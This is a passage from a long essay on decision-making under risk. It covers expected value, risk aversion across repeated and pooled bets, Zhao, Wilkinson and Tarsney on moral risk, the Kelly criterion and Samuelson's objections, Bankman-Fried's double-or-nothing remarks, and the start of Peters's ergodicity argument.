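A failure may also end the researcher's career. Suppose she has time for four ten-year projects, each either ordinary or ambitious, and nobody will employ her again after a failure. Even if she is risk-neutral, she should do ordinary work for thirty years and take on an ambitious project only in the last ten, which gives an expected total of 3 + 2 = 5 units. Starting with an ambitious project would give her only about 2.2. If she could continue after a failure, she should choose four ambitious projects, worth 8 units on average. The funder can continue, because each failure costs it only 0.5% of its budget.

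Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, described its approach in 2016 as "hits-based giving". It expected many of its grants to fail and hoped that a few very large successes would make up for them. A favourite example of such a success is Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. To tell whether this approach does better than safer giving, one has to count the failed grants as well as the famous successes.

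Even a complete record of 200 grants would be weak evidence that the funder's strategy works. If the true chance of success were 2% instead of 5%, each grant would return only 0.8 units on average per unit spent. The funder would still have a 21% chance of seeing total returns exceed total costs, and might then conclude that its strategy worked.

### Moving the risk to a group

A salary lets the researcher work on an ambitious project without risking her income. Suppose the project earns $4 million with probability 5%, and an ordinary job pays $100,000. An employer who hires 200 such researchers and keeps their earnings can pay each of them $120,000 whether or not she succeeds. The salaries cost $24 million, which six successes would cover. The projects earn $40 million on average, and the chance of fewer than six successes is about 6%.

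Insurance transfers risk in the same way. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, points out that an insurer can profit from its customers' risks even if it is as risk-averse as they are. Because the insurer holds many policies, it can rightly choose differently from them.

A guaranteed salary weakens the researcher's incentive to succeed, so an employer may leave her some of the risk by paying a bonus for success. The salary also protects only her income, and she still has a 95% chance of spending her career on a failed project. Whether that should stop her depends on whether she judges the project alone or as one of the 200.

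### Choosing as one of many

Zhao argues that someone choosing for moral reasons should think about the whole series. In Zhao's main example, a disease has infected 1,000 people. One response has a 50% chance of saving them all and otherwise saves nobody. The other is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the safe response, although the risky one saves 500 on average.

Zhao claims that, for a long series of independent choices, all but extraordinarily risk-averse agents would rather always take the option with the higher expected moral value than always take the safer one. The choices can differ, as long as no single one has stakes large enough to outweigh the rest. In 100 cases like the epidemic, always choosing the risky response has a 1.8% chance of saving fewer people than always choosing the safe one. (Zhao's figure of 2.8% includes ties.) Zhao then argues that an agent should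 make each choice according to the plan she prefers for the whole series.

The series might contain all the choices an agent makes in her life, as in Thoma's argument for resolute choice, or it might contain everyone's choices. In the second case, Zhao appeals to a form of rule consequentialism, on which an agent should follow the rule she would most prefer everyone to adopt.

Her choice of series can change which response she prefers. An official with r(p) = p² prefers the safe response if the series contains up to seven such epidemics, and the risky one if it contains eight or more. Few officials will face eight such epidemics, but eight agencies around the world might each face one.

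If only the official's own lifetime counts, an official about to retire and one just starting out may have different duties in the same epidemic. Zhao accepts this and replies that past commitments, such as promises, also affect what people ought to do. Zhao also concedes that the lifetime argument does not cover a choice with far higher stakes than all the agent's other choices.

Counting everyone's choices avoids these problems, but the official does not control the other agencies and may prefer the safe response whatever they do. Zhao replies that she would then be making an exception for herself that she could not justify to others in the same position. This objection seems weaker than the usual complaint about people who break useful rules, such as tax evaders, who benefit from services that others pay for. An official who plays safe takes nothing from the agencies that accept the risk.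 Like Peirce's appeal to an unlimited community, Zhao's argument is most convincing to someone who already identifies with the group.

A larger group also helps only if its bets are independent, and they would not be if all the agencies used the same untested drug. Similarly, Zhao recognises that repeated bets on one moral theory do not average out, because the true moral theory is the same on every occasion.

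Zhao's claim about long series excludes agents whose utility falls exponentially. Like Wilkinson's theorem on repeated bets, it also needs a condition on risk aversion when outcomes are good. Suppose an official's utility from saving v thousand people is 1 − e^(−v) for v ≥ 0 and falls in a straight line below zero. In a single epidemic she is only mildly cautious, and would choose the risky response if its chance of success were above 52%. But her risk aversion is constant across all possible results, so she prefers the safe response however many epidemics there are in the series.

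### Choices as evidence about other people's choices

Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, brings in other people's choices differently. According to *evidential decision theory*, an agent should judge an option by what she would expect to happen if she learned that she had chosen it, including things the choice does not cause. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. You can take only a closed box, or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. Your choice cannot change the contents, but taking only the closed box is strong evidence that the million is there, so an evidential decision theorist leaves the $1,000.

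Wilkinson applies this to moral choices. The universe may contain a vast number of agents like you who face similar decisions. Choosing a risky option gives you evidence that more of them choose it too. On moral theories that add up good and bad results wherever they occur, their results matter as much as yours, so you should evaluate your choice as if it settled a large number of bets, although you cause only one of them.

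If the number of similar agents is finite, some risk-averse agents will still disagree with a risk-neutral one. Wilkinson compares rescuing one person for certain with a 1 in 37 chance of rescuing 38. He reports that an agent with the risk function r(p) = p² prefers the gamble when it is repeated 1,000 times, but such an agent needs about 16,500 repetitions.

The full conclusion requires infinitely many similar agents. Wilkinson takes this possibility seriously because several leading cosmological theories describe an infinite universe. The total value would then be infinite whichever option you chose, so he compares the options within a region that grows outwards from any starting point. If the results are independent, then with probability 1 the option with the higher expected value eventually has the larger total and keeps it as the region grows. Any plausible attitude to risk therefore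 favours that option.

Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such agents. Wilkinson argues that even a probability of 1% or 0.1% would be enough, because an infinite gain would outweigh any finite loss. He admits that this step fails under some risk-averse theories, but thinks those theories have bizarre consequences elsewhere. But people who refuse to base their choices on small chances of enormous gains are unlikely to make an exception here.

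The argument also assumes that you learn something from your choice that you had not already learned from your desires, and that more agents choose as you do than choose the opposite. The results must be nearly independent too. Wilkinson allows for some dependence if it weakens with distance, but often it will not. If a fusion reactor design fails because of the laws of physics, it fails for every similar researcher in the universe, so all their attempts amount to one very large bet.

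Samuelson's colleague could not use this argument, because he cared about his own winnings. Evidence that distant strangers were also winning would not make the coin bet more attractive to him.

### Unrelated risks in the background

Other risks can affect a choice even when the choice provides no evidence about them. In his paper on the long run, Wilkinson considers an agent who chooses once between two options and will then take a long series of unrelated bets whichever she picks. According to his theorems, she prefers the option with the higher expected value if the series is long enough, whether she follows expected utility theory (Theorem 3) or Buchak's theory (Theorem 4).

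Under Buchak's theory, this happens because the variances of independent bets add. An agent with r(p) = p² subtracts from her expected total an amount roughly proportional to the total's standard deviation. The thin-edge bet alone has a standard deviation of about 10. If her other bets have a combined standard deviation of 1,000, the thin-edge bet raises it by only about 0.05. This increases her deduction for risk by 0.03 units, which is still more than the bet's edge of 0.01. She accepts the bet once her other bets have a combined standard deviation of about 2,850, which would take roughly 8 million coin flips that each pay 2 units or nothing.

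Theorem 3, like Theorem 1, is too broad. The agent with utility −e^(−v) − e^(−2v), who refuses the thin-edge bet however many times it is offered, also refuses it whatever independent risks she already carries. Those risks multiply the expected value of each term by a positive number, and the certain unit has the higher expected value on both terms.

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) shows that a suitable background can sometimes determine which option to choose under almost every attitude to risk. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. If a coin is fair, a ticket that pays $2 on tails dominates one that pays $1 on heads, although it pays less if the coin lands heads. Expected utility theory and Buchak's theory both require agents to prefer the dominant option.

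Tarsney's main example has the same shape as the coin bet, with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. It does not dominate doing nothing, which is certain to avoid a death. But suppose the agent cares about the total value in the world and is uncertain how much there is already. For any level x, the gamble can affect whether the total reaches x in two ways:

- It lifts the total to x or higher if the background is up to 2 units below x and the gamble succeeds.
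- It drops the total below x if the background is less than 1 unit above x and the gamble fails.

Success and failure are equally likely, and the range below x is twice as wide as the range above it, so the gamble raises the chance of reaching x unless the background's probability density rises steeply near x. If the density never changes by more than a factor of two within 3 units, the gamble dominates doing nothing.

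This requires a background with heavy enough tails. A bell curve's tails are too thin, because its density changes faster and faster further from the centre. Tarsney often uses a *Laplace distribution*, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of a central peak. For a Laplace background, the table gives the narrowest 95% range that makes each running example dominant. The unit is the possible loss in the coin bet, the stake in the long shot, and the certain unit in the thin-edge choice.

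| Choice | 95% range of background needed |
|---|---|
| Coin bet or nothing | ±6.2 |
| Long shot or nothing | ±73 |
| Thin-edge bet or the certain unit | ±15,000 |

For the coin bet this is only ±$620, and most people's future wealth is far more uncertain. A background this wide would give exponential agents an expected utility of minus infinity for every option, so those who refuse the coin bet are not counterexamples. But if there is a limit to how much someone can lose, refusing always gives a better worst case, so the coin bet cannot strictly dominate refusing. The result applies better to an agent concerned with all the value in the world than to one concerned with her bank balance.

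This argument does not apply to gambles with very high stakes and a small chance of success. Tarsney considers a background with a 95% range of ±500 lives and a gamble with a 50% chance of causing one death. If success would save two lives, the gamble has positive expected value when the chance of success is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing when that chance is above about 25.2%. If success would save 2,000 lives, the expected value is positive above 0.025%, but the gamble dominates only above 0.3%.

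An even larger prize would hardly lower that last figure. When x is low, the probability that the background is within one unit above x is about 0.6% of the probability that it is below x. Failure carries a 50% chance of losing that one unit, so the chance of success must be at least 0.3% to compensate, however many lives success would save. An agent who requires dominance may therefore refuse a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

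Wilkinson's theorems have a similar limit. For any fixed number of background bets, some choice has stakes high enough that a risk-averse agent would prefer the safe option. He suggests that a political leader's decision to start a war is an example. The theorems also assume that the background is independent of the choice, which is doubtful for some of the highest-stakes choices. For example, the benefit of preventing human extinction depends on how good the future would be if humanity survived.

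### Caring about one's own difference

The researcher may care about what she herself achieves as well as the total. If so, other people's successes don't reduce her 95% chance of making no difference. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* distinguishes this attitude from aversion to the worst states of the world and from dislike of unclear probabilities.

Aversion to making no difference could explain why some donors split their gifts. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, describe a donor who thinks each of two charities has a 50% chance of doing no good. If the charities' results are independent, dividing the money lowers the chance of wasting the whole gift from 50% to 25%. The same attitude counts against work to prevent human extinction, because one donor's money will almost certainly change nothing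 there. Someone averse instead to the worst states of the world might well favour such work.

Greaves and colleagues argue that this attitude conflicts with pure benevolence, the wish that the world go better. They use an example like this one, in which the entries are the total value in the world after a coin toss:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
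| B | 10 | 21 |

Suppose the world will have 10 units if a fair coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, before an agent adds anything. Option A adds 10 units either way, while option B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails. If the agent's utility is the square root of the amount she adds, she prefers A, because its expected utility is √10 ≈ 3.2 and B's is ½√21 ≈ 2.3. But A gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20 units, and B gives it an even chance of 10 or 21. B stochastically dominates A, so her concern for her own contribution leads her to choose the worse prospect for the world.

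Such agents can also do worse as a group. In another example, Rio and Renzo each choose between saving two lives while causing a small harm, and a gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one succeeds. If both gamble, they are certain to save four lives without causing any harm. But each dislikes the risk of saving nobody himself, so both choose the safe option, and together they save four lives but cause the harm twice.

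The 200 researchers have a similar problem, although they cannot be certain of the result. If they all do ordinary work, they produce 200 units of good. If they all take the long shot, they produce 400 on average and have a 97% chance of producing at least 200. If each researcher avoids the long shot because it will probably fail, the group gives up half the good it could expect to do.

Greaves and colleagues leave open whether people may sometimes care about the difference they personally make, and suggest that they may want their lives to be more meaningful. This seems a reasonable motive for a researcher, since her career takes up most of her working life. It is less convincing for a donor, who gives up much less if one gift achieves nothing.

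St Jules (2024) objects in *Better difference-making views* that measuring a difference requires a default to compare with, usually doing nothing. Suppose acting and doing nothing each have a 50% chance of causing a tornado, but acting causes one exactly when doing nothing would not. The two prospects are equally good, yet an agent averse to risk in the difference she makes prefers doing nothing, because acting might cause a tornado that would not have happened otherwise. Similarly, if her default is a donation she has already arranged, she will be reluctant to switch to a better charity.

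One of St Jules's remedies is to sort each option's equally likely results from worst to best before comparing them with the default. In the coin-toss example, A then adds 10 and 10 while B adds 10 and 11, so the agent correctly prefers B. But B would actually add nothing on heads and 21 on tails, so an agent who wants to be sure that she herself makes a difference still has her original reason to choose A.

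## Bets that compound and the Kelly rule

A funder that makes 200 grants can carry on after one fails, but someone who stakes everything she has on each bet, including her earlier winnings, is left with nothing after a single loss. The size of each stake therefore matters as well as the number of bets.

With a fixed stake, each toss in the coin bet adds $200 to the agent's wealth or subtracts $100, however much she has. If she instead stakes a fixed share of her current wealth, each toss multiplies her wealth. If that share is half, at the same two-to-one odds, a win doubles her wealth and a loss halves it, so a win and a loss in either order leave her where she began. Yet each toss raises her expected wealth by 25%, because ½ × 2 + ½ × ½ = 1.25.

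The forum post *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* works through this game for 100 tosses, starting with $100. With 50 wins, the gambler finishes with $100. With 51 she has $400, and with 49 she has $25. The last two results are equally likely and average $212.50. Expected wealth grows because lucky gamblers gain far more than unlucky ones lose, but a gambler with average luck makes no gain.

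A bettor who stakes only part of her money each time never loses all of it, provided she can divide it as finely as she likes. Each loss makes her next stake smaller. If she stakes everything each time, her first loss leaves her with nothing to bet.

### The share that grows fastest

John Kelly, an associate of the information theorist Claude Shannon, worked out in 1956 how much to stake. Suppose a bet wins b for every unit staked with probability p, and loses the stake with probability q = 1 − p. An agent who starts with W₀ and always stakes a share f of her wealth has, after n bets and k wins,

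W₀ × (1 + bf)ᵏ × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. By the law of large numbers, the proportion of wins approaches p, so the average growth in the logarithm of her wealth approaches

g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + q ln(1 − f).

This is also the expected change in the logarithm of her wealth from a single bet. It is highest where its slope is zero, which means that pb/(1 + bf) = q/(1 − f). Solving for f gives the Kelly stake,

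f = p − q/b.

*A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* describes the simplest case, an even-money bet with probability p of winning, for which the Kelly stake is a fraction 2p − 1 of wealth. For a bet that wins b per unit staked, the Kelly stake is the expected gain per unit staked divided by b, so an agent with no edge stakes nothing.

| Bet | Kelly stake | Long-run growth per bet at that stake | Stake at which growth falls to zero |
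|---|---|---|---|
| Even money, won 60% of the time | 20% | 2.0% | 39% |
| Coin bet | 25% | 6.1% | 50% |
| Long shot | 2.6% | 1.0% | 6.3% |

The long shot returns twice its cost on average, but if an agent keeps staking 7% of her wealth on it, her wealth will almost certainly shrink towards zero.

Some bets can lose only part of the stake. For these, *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon’s Information Theory and Applications* gives a more general formula, which divides the expected gain per unit by the product of the possible gain and the possible loss. In an example of Samuelson's, included in lecture notes from Fight Finance, every dollar invested becomes $2.70 or $0.30 with equal probability. The Kelly stake is 0.5/(1.7 × 0.7), or 42% of wealth, and wealth then grows by about 10% a round in the long run. Investing everything earns 50% a round on average, but one win and one loss together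 turn each dollar into 81 cents.

### Ten rounds of a favourable bet

The next table compares four ways of playing ten rounds of the 60% bet. Amounts are multiples of starting wealth.

| Share staked | Expected wealth | Median wealth | Worst result | Chance of finishing behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.16 | 0.35 | 37% |
| 20% (Kelly) | 1.48 | 1.22 | 0.11 | 37% |
| 40% | 2.16 | 0.98 | 0.006 | 62% |
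| 100% | 6.19 | 0 | 0 | 99.4% |

Someone who stakes everything in every round has a 0.6% chance of winning all ten and finishing with 1,024 times her starting wealth, and a 99.4% chance of finishing with nothing.

A risk-neutral agent should still stake everything in every round. With one round left and wealth w, a stake of s gives her an expected w + 0.2s, which is highest when s = w. She then expects to finish with 1.2w. Now suppose that with m rounds left her best plan is to stake everything each time, which multiplies her expected wealth by 1.2ᵐ. With m + 1 rounds left, a stake of s gives her an expected

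1.2ᵐ × (w + 0.2s),

which is again highest when s = w. By induction, she stakes everything however many rounds remain. The same argument works for any bet with a positive expected value.

The proof shows that someone who wants the highest expected wealth should be guided by expected value however many bets she makes, although people sometimes recommend the Kelly rule when there are many. The number of rounds doesn't matter to an agent with logarithmic utility either. The logarithm of her final wealth is a sum with one term for each round, so she maximises each term separately and stakes 20% whether she will bet once or a thousand times.

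The same is true of agents with constant relative risk aversion. An agent with square-root utility stakes 38.5% in every round, and one whose utility is −1/w stakes 10.1%. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* cites a proof by the economist Jan Mossin that only logarithmic and power functions let an agent treat each round as if it were her last. The post's author had hoped to show that a long series of bets would push most agents towards logarithmic behaviour, but Mossin's result rules this out, since the square-root agent stakes 38.5% however many rounds there are.

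So an agent with logarithmic utility has reason to follow the Kelly rule even for a single bet. *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards*, a post from March 2026, asks readers how much they would stake on a single even-money bet with a 75% chance of winning, and suggests that most would choose far too little. The Kelly stake is 50% of total wealth, which for a young person with small savings and secure future earnings could well be more than she has in the bank.

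In practice people also stake too much. Elm Wealth (2016) notes that a larger stake on the 60% bet raises the expected result but skews the outcomes so much that a risk-averse player should stake well below 100% of their money. When Victor Haghani, the firm's founder, and Richard Dewey gave people $25 to bet on a coin with a 60% chance of heads, about 30% of them lost it all.

Those players were not even maximising expected winnings, because the experiment capped the payout at $250. The proof that a risk-neutral agent stakes everything no longer works, since she receives nothing above the cap. If she has 300 tosses, her best plan starts with stakes below Kelly's $5 and earns about $247 on average, compared with about $238 for following the Kelly rule up to the cap.

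### What the rule guarantees

The mathematician Leo Breiman proved in 1961 that the Kelly rule almost surely outgrows any essentially different strategy, such as always staking some other share. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, quotes a version from the economist Harry Markowitz, in which the Kelly investor, with probability 1, eventually moves ahead and stays there. This happens because g is higher at the Kelly stake than at any other, and by the law of large numbers the gap in growth eventually outweighs any run of luck.

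By the bell-curve estimate, a Kelly bettor on the 60% bet needs about 263 bets for a 95% chance of being ahead, while a gambler with fixed stakes needs about 65, provided she can cover her losses along the way. The Kelly bettor needs more because it takes a 25% gain to recover from a 20% loss, so she is ahead only if she has won more than 55% of her bets. With fixed stakes, winning more than half is enough.

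Defenders of the rule also point out that it maximises median wealth in the long run. Over a short series, another strategy can beat it more than half the time, although some defenders say that none can. In a single round of the 60% bet, someone who stakes everything finishes ahead of a Kelly bettor 60% of the time.

The Kelly rule also does not protect an agent from heavy losses. Ziemba describes a simulation that he and Donald Hausch published in 1986, in which investors started with $1,000 and made 700 independent bets, each with an expected gain of 14% of the stake. Ziemba and Hausch ran the series 1,000 times with Kelly stakes and 1,000 times with half those stakes.

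| | Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Mean final wealth | $48,135 | $13,069 |
| Finished with more than $1,000 | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Finished with more than $100,000 | 16.6% | 0.1% |

One Kelly investor lost 98% of her money over 700 favourable bets. Ziemba cites this loss in agreeing with Samuelson, who had written to him that the Kelly rule never guarantees a better retirement fund than other rules, however long the run of bets.

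### Samuelson's objection

Samuelson's main objection was that the Kelly rule maximises expected utility only for an agent with logarithmic utility. He argued that other agents should not adopt it merely because it will very probably leave them richer.

After 100 rounds of the 60% bet, a Kelly bettor has an 82% chance of being richer than the square-root agent. But she values her own plan as much as a guaranteed 50 times her starting wealth, and the Kelly rule as much as a guaranteed 20 times. Over 1,000 rounds, the Kelly bettor's chance of being richer rises to 99.9%, while the ratio between the two values grows from about 2.6 to about 11,700. Her preference for her own plan therefore gets stronger as the number of rounds increases, even though that plan becomes more likely to leave her poorer than the Kelly rule would.

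The post *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility*, by SimonM, argues instead that the rule is about repeated bets, and follows from certain long-run goals without any assumption about utility. This is mathematically correct. Someone who only wants to be ahead of her rivals in the end, with a probability as close to 1 as possible, should follow the Kelly rule. But that goal gives no weight to how far ahead or behind she might be. The same is true of the rule of choosing whichever option is more likely to leave her better off, which led to circular preferences.

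*Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* raises a similar objection to maximising the median, which ignores how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. The post still defends the Kelly rule as a decent rule of thumb, because people's utility seems roughly logarithmic in money. This defence is modest, but it is probably the best one for an individual investor.

### Decisions that depend on freak histories

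Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (Larry Samuelson, not Paul) work out what expected utility requires over very long horizons in *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (2026). They study an investor who chooses a plan once and lets the results compound. The law of large numbers makes it nearly certain that good and bad rounds will occur in roughly their expected proportions. But for most utility functions, this typical history has almost no effect on the investor's decision.

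The probability of an unusual proportion of wins shrinks exponentially as the number of rounds grows. With a power function, however, the utility of such a history can grow exponentially too. One particular proportion then has the best combination of probability and utility, and in a long enough series it outweighs all the others. For an agent with constant relative risk aversion η below 1, it is the proportion that maximises

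r − I/(1 − η),

where r is the growth rate of her wealth in that history and I is the rate at which the history's probability shrinks. For η above 1, it is the proportion that minimises r + I/(η − 1).

On the 60% bet, the square-root agent (η = ½) stakes 38.5% of her wealth, which is the Kelly stake for someone who expects to win 69.2% of her bets. Her actual chance of winning that often over 1,000 rounds is about one in a billion. The agent with utility −1/w (η = 2) bets as if she will win only 55.1% of the time. As η approaches 1, utility becomes logarithmic, the implied win rate approaches the true 60%, and the stake approaches the Kelly stake.

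Eden and colleagues conclude that, if the horizon is long enough, such an investor should not accept any fixed cut in her growth rate, however small, in return for a perfect forecast of the proportion of good rounds. Her plan is already the best one for the only history that carries much weight in her decision, so the forecast is worth very little to her. She might still pay a one-off price for it.

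They also consider agents who are attracted by extraordinary wealth and terrified of ruin, such as one whose utility from wealth w is w − 1/w. She can hold cash, which loses 3% a round, or a stock that gains 10% with probability 95% and otherwise loses 80%. If she puts everything into the stock, her expected wealth grows by 5.5% a round, but the expected value of 1/w grows by 11.4%, so her fear of ruin eventually outweighs the attraction of wealth. She will hold at most about 87% in the stock, the share at which both grow by around 4.4% a round.

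This caution would puzzle an observer, because the agent becomes rich in nearly every history and is almost risk-neutral at high levels of wealth. She is cautious because of the rare histories in which she does not become rich, which she and the observer will almost certainly never see.

These results support Paul Samuelson's claim that the Kelly rule is wrong for most agents who maximise expected utility. But they also make expected utility look less attractive as a guide to the distant future. The exponential agent turned down a hundred coin bets because of outcomes with a probability of 3 in 100 billion. When bets compound, agents with much more ordinary utility functions also make choices that depend on such unlikely outcomes. To choose well, an agent would need to know her utility at levels of wealth nobody has experienced and the probabilities of events nobody can observe. Eden and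 colleagues ask, without taking a side, whether it is rational to maximise expected utility over such long horizons.

In the LessWrong post *What Is The Basin Of Convergence For Kelly Betting?*, johnswentworth (2025) asked which utility functions lead an agent to the Kelly rule over a long series of bets. The logarithm of wealth is a sum of independent terms, so it roughly follows a bell curve. A risk-neutral agent cares mostly about the upper tail of that curve, and an agent who only wants to stay above some low level of wealth cares mostly about the lower tail. johnswentworth suspected that a class of utility functions between these two extremes depends on the typical result, but could not say which.

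A commenter replied by citing Samuelson's proof that, among functions with constant relative risk aversion, only the logarithm leads an agent to bet close to the Kelly stake over a long series. Some functions outside that family do so too. Suppose an agent's utility is the cube of the logarithm of her wealth. In a typical history, her utility grows only as the cube of the number of rounds, while the probability of an atypical history shrinks exponentially. If she has to choose a fixed share of her wealth to bet in every round of a long enough series, she will therefore choose something very close to the Kelly stake. So a class of such functions does exist, but it excludes every power function, including those that economists use most often.

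### Staking less than Kelly

Even people who like the Kelly rule often stake only a fixed fraction of what it prescribes, a practice called *fractional Kelly*. In *Optimal Betting*, Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025) call the full strategy "rather aggressive" and propose measuring its risk by how much the growth of wealth fluctuates. With full Kelly stakes on the 60% bet, the expected total growth in the logarithm of wealth is smaller than the standard deviation of that growth for about the first 97 rounds.

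The post *Never Go Full Kelly* gives two reasons for betting less than the Kelly rule recommends. One is that most people cannot tolerate the swings in wealth. A Kelly bettor on the 60% bet has a 40% to 50% chance of losing half her starting wealth at some point, even though she will almost surely grow rich in the end. Half Kelly lowers that chance to between 9% and 12% and reduces her growth rate by only a quarter, because g is nearly flat around its peak. She also needs only about 116 bets for a 95% chance of being ahead, compared with 263 at full Kelly.

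The other reason is that people rarely know their edge. If the agent thinks she wins 60% of the time but the true figure is 55%, the right stake is 10%. If she stakes 20%, her wealth very slowly shrinks. Staking too little does much less harm. If she stakes 10% when the true figure is 60%, her wealth still grows by 1.5% a round.

Half Kelly is the same as averaging your own estimate of the chance of winning with the chance at which the odds would be fair, then staking the full Kelly amount for that average. For the 60% bet, the average of 60% and 50% is 55%, and the Kelly stake is 10%. Averaging is sensible if the person offering the odds may know as much as you do.

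Ziemba reports that Samuelson suggested in their letters that half Kelly, or the utility function −1/w, fits investors' behaviour better than the logarithm does. For the 60% bet, half Kelly and −1/w give nearly the same stakes, 10% and 10.1%.

### How much wealth a bet requires

The Kelly rule assumes that an agent can choose her stake. Often she can only take a bet or leave it. Foster and Hart (2007), in *An Operational Measure of Riskiness*, asked how rich she must be to accept such bets repeatedly without risking bankruptcy, by which they mean that her wealth dwindles towards zero. They define the riskiness of a bet X as the wealth R at which accepting it leaves the expected logarithm of wealth unchanged:

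E[ln(1 + X/R)] = 0.

For the coin bet, (1 + 200/R) × (1 − 100/R) = 1, so R = $200. An agent with $200 who risks $100 is staking half their wealth, the fraction at which growth falls to zero. The long shot has a riskiness of about 15.8 times its stake.

Foster and Hart proved that an agent is sure to avoid bankruptcy if and only if she never accepts a bet whose riskiness exceeds her current wealth. Someone with logarithmic utility would accept and reject the same bets, apart from borderline cases. But the proof does not rely on utility, so it gives a reason for caution to anyone who wants to avoid ruin above all.

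Foster and Hart's rule guarantees that an agent never goes broke, but it can make her stop betting while she still has money. Suppose she has $300 and can take coin bets at full size for as long as she likes. If she takes every bet she can cover, she has a 24% chance of eventually losing everything. If she follows the rule, she stops when her wealth falls below $200, and she has a 38% chance of getting stuck with $100. If she kept betting from there, she would have a 62% chance of losing it all, but otherwise her wealth would grow without limit.

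The measure can also require much less wealth than the coin bet suggests. Hellmann and Riedel (2015) showed that the equation has no solution for many bets with a continuous range of results, and that the natural extension sets the riskiness of these bets equal to their largest possible loss. For example, a bet whose result is equally likely to fall anywhere between −$100 and $200 has the same expected value and worst case as the coin bet. But its riskiness is only $100, so an agent can accept it with barely enough wealth to cover the worst case.

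### Double or nothing with the world

Few people who endorse risk neutrality have accepted its consequences for repeated bets as openly as Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. In a January 2022 interview, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it.

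Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it, and keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried accepted on the condition that the new Earth be in a separate universe. Otherwise people from the first Earth might have settled it anyway, and the value would not really double. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

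Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02. After ten rounds there is a 1 in 840 chance of 1,024 Earths and otherwise nothing, so the expected number is 1.22. If value is proportional to the number of Earths, and the number of rounds is fixed in advance, the proof for the risk-neutral agent applies and she should play every round. She is making no error about probability, so anyone who objects must deny either that value is proportional to the number of Earths or that only expected value matters.

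There are good reasons to doubt the premise about value. It assumes that creating enough other people could make up for the death of everyone alive, and that it doesn't matter whether the people at risk would agree to the bet. Someone could reject both assumptions and still be risk-neutral about lives saved in an ordinary medical programme.

The game is worse if there is no last round. Playing another round always has a higher expected value than stopping, so a risk-neutral agent never stops and is certain to destroy everything. She needs to limit the number of rounds, but risk neutrality gives her no reason to choose any limit over a higher one.

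Logarithmic utility avoids this result but goes to the other extreme. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an agent with that utility refuses any chance of losing everything, even one in a trillion, whatever the prize, much like the maximin agent who would not board a plane. When betting money, she can usually avoid the problem by staking only part of her wealth, but a gamble with the Earth can't be scaled down in this way.

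Risk neutrality is easier to defend for a donor's money, because other donors support the same causes. Suppose a donor provides 0.1% of a cause's funds and can stake her whole contribution on a 51% chance of doubling it. She puts only 0.1% of the total at risk, well below the Kelly stake of 2%. But if a donor who provides half the funds did the same, and the cause kept betting half its money this way, its funds would typically shrink by about 12% a round. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, had introduced Bankman-Fried as the largest single source of funding committed to effective altruist projects, so his position was much closer to the second donor's.

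A donor who is risk-neutral about the good she does need not be risk-neutral about money. Suppose she has $1 million, and tomorrow she could fund a project that needs exactly that sum and does ten times as much good as her other options. If she stakes everything today on a double-or-nothing bet with a 51% chance of winning, she has a 49% chance of being unable to fund the project. If she wins, she can do 11 units of good, 10 through the project and 1 with the other $1 million. The bet therefore raises her expected wealth but lowers her expected good from 10 units to 0.51 × 11, or about 5.6.

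FTX collapsed in November 2022, and 80,000 Hours withdrew its endorsement of Bankman-Fried that month. He later received a 25-year prison sentence for defrauding FTX's customers (Confino 2024, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*). We cannot tell from his answers to Cowen how far his attitude to risk contributed to the collapse. The fraud does not refute risk neutrality either, because he had no right to stake customers' money without their consent, however favourable the bet.

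## Time averages, group averages and the ergodicity dispute

A gambler who stakes too much of her wealth on favourable bets will almost certainly see it shrink, even though her expected wealth grows. The physicist Ole Peters thinks economists have misunderstood this difference for about 350 years. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, Peters (2019) argues that an agent should judge a gamble by how fast her own wealth would grow over time, and that this standard can replace utility. Several economists have replied that he misunderstands expected utility theory.

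A quantity is *ergodic* if its average over a long time for one agent equals its average over many agents at one time. Winnings from the coin bet at fixed stakes are ergodic. One person who keeps tossing will average about $50 a toss in the long run, and a large crowd in which each person tosses once will average about the same. When bets compound, one agent's wealth can grow over time at a different rate from the crowd's mean wealth.

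### Peters's game

In Peters's standard example, a player's wealth rises by 50% if a coin lands heads and falls by 40% if it lands tails. Each round multiplies mean wealth by ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the group average is a gain of 5% a round. But a player who gets one head and one tail ends with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times what she had, which is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round. By the law of large numbers, her share of heads almost certainly approaches one half over many rounds, so her time average approaches a loss of about 5.1% a round.

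The amounts below are multiples of starting wealth.

| Rounds | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 25% |
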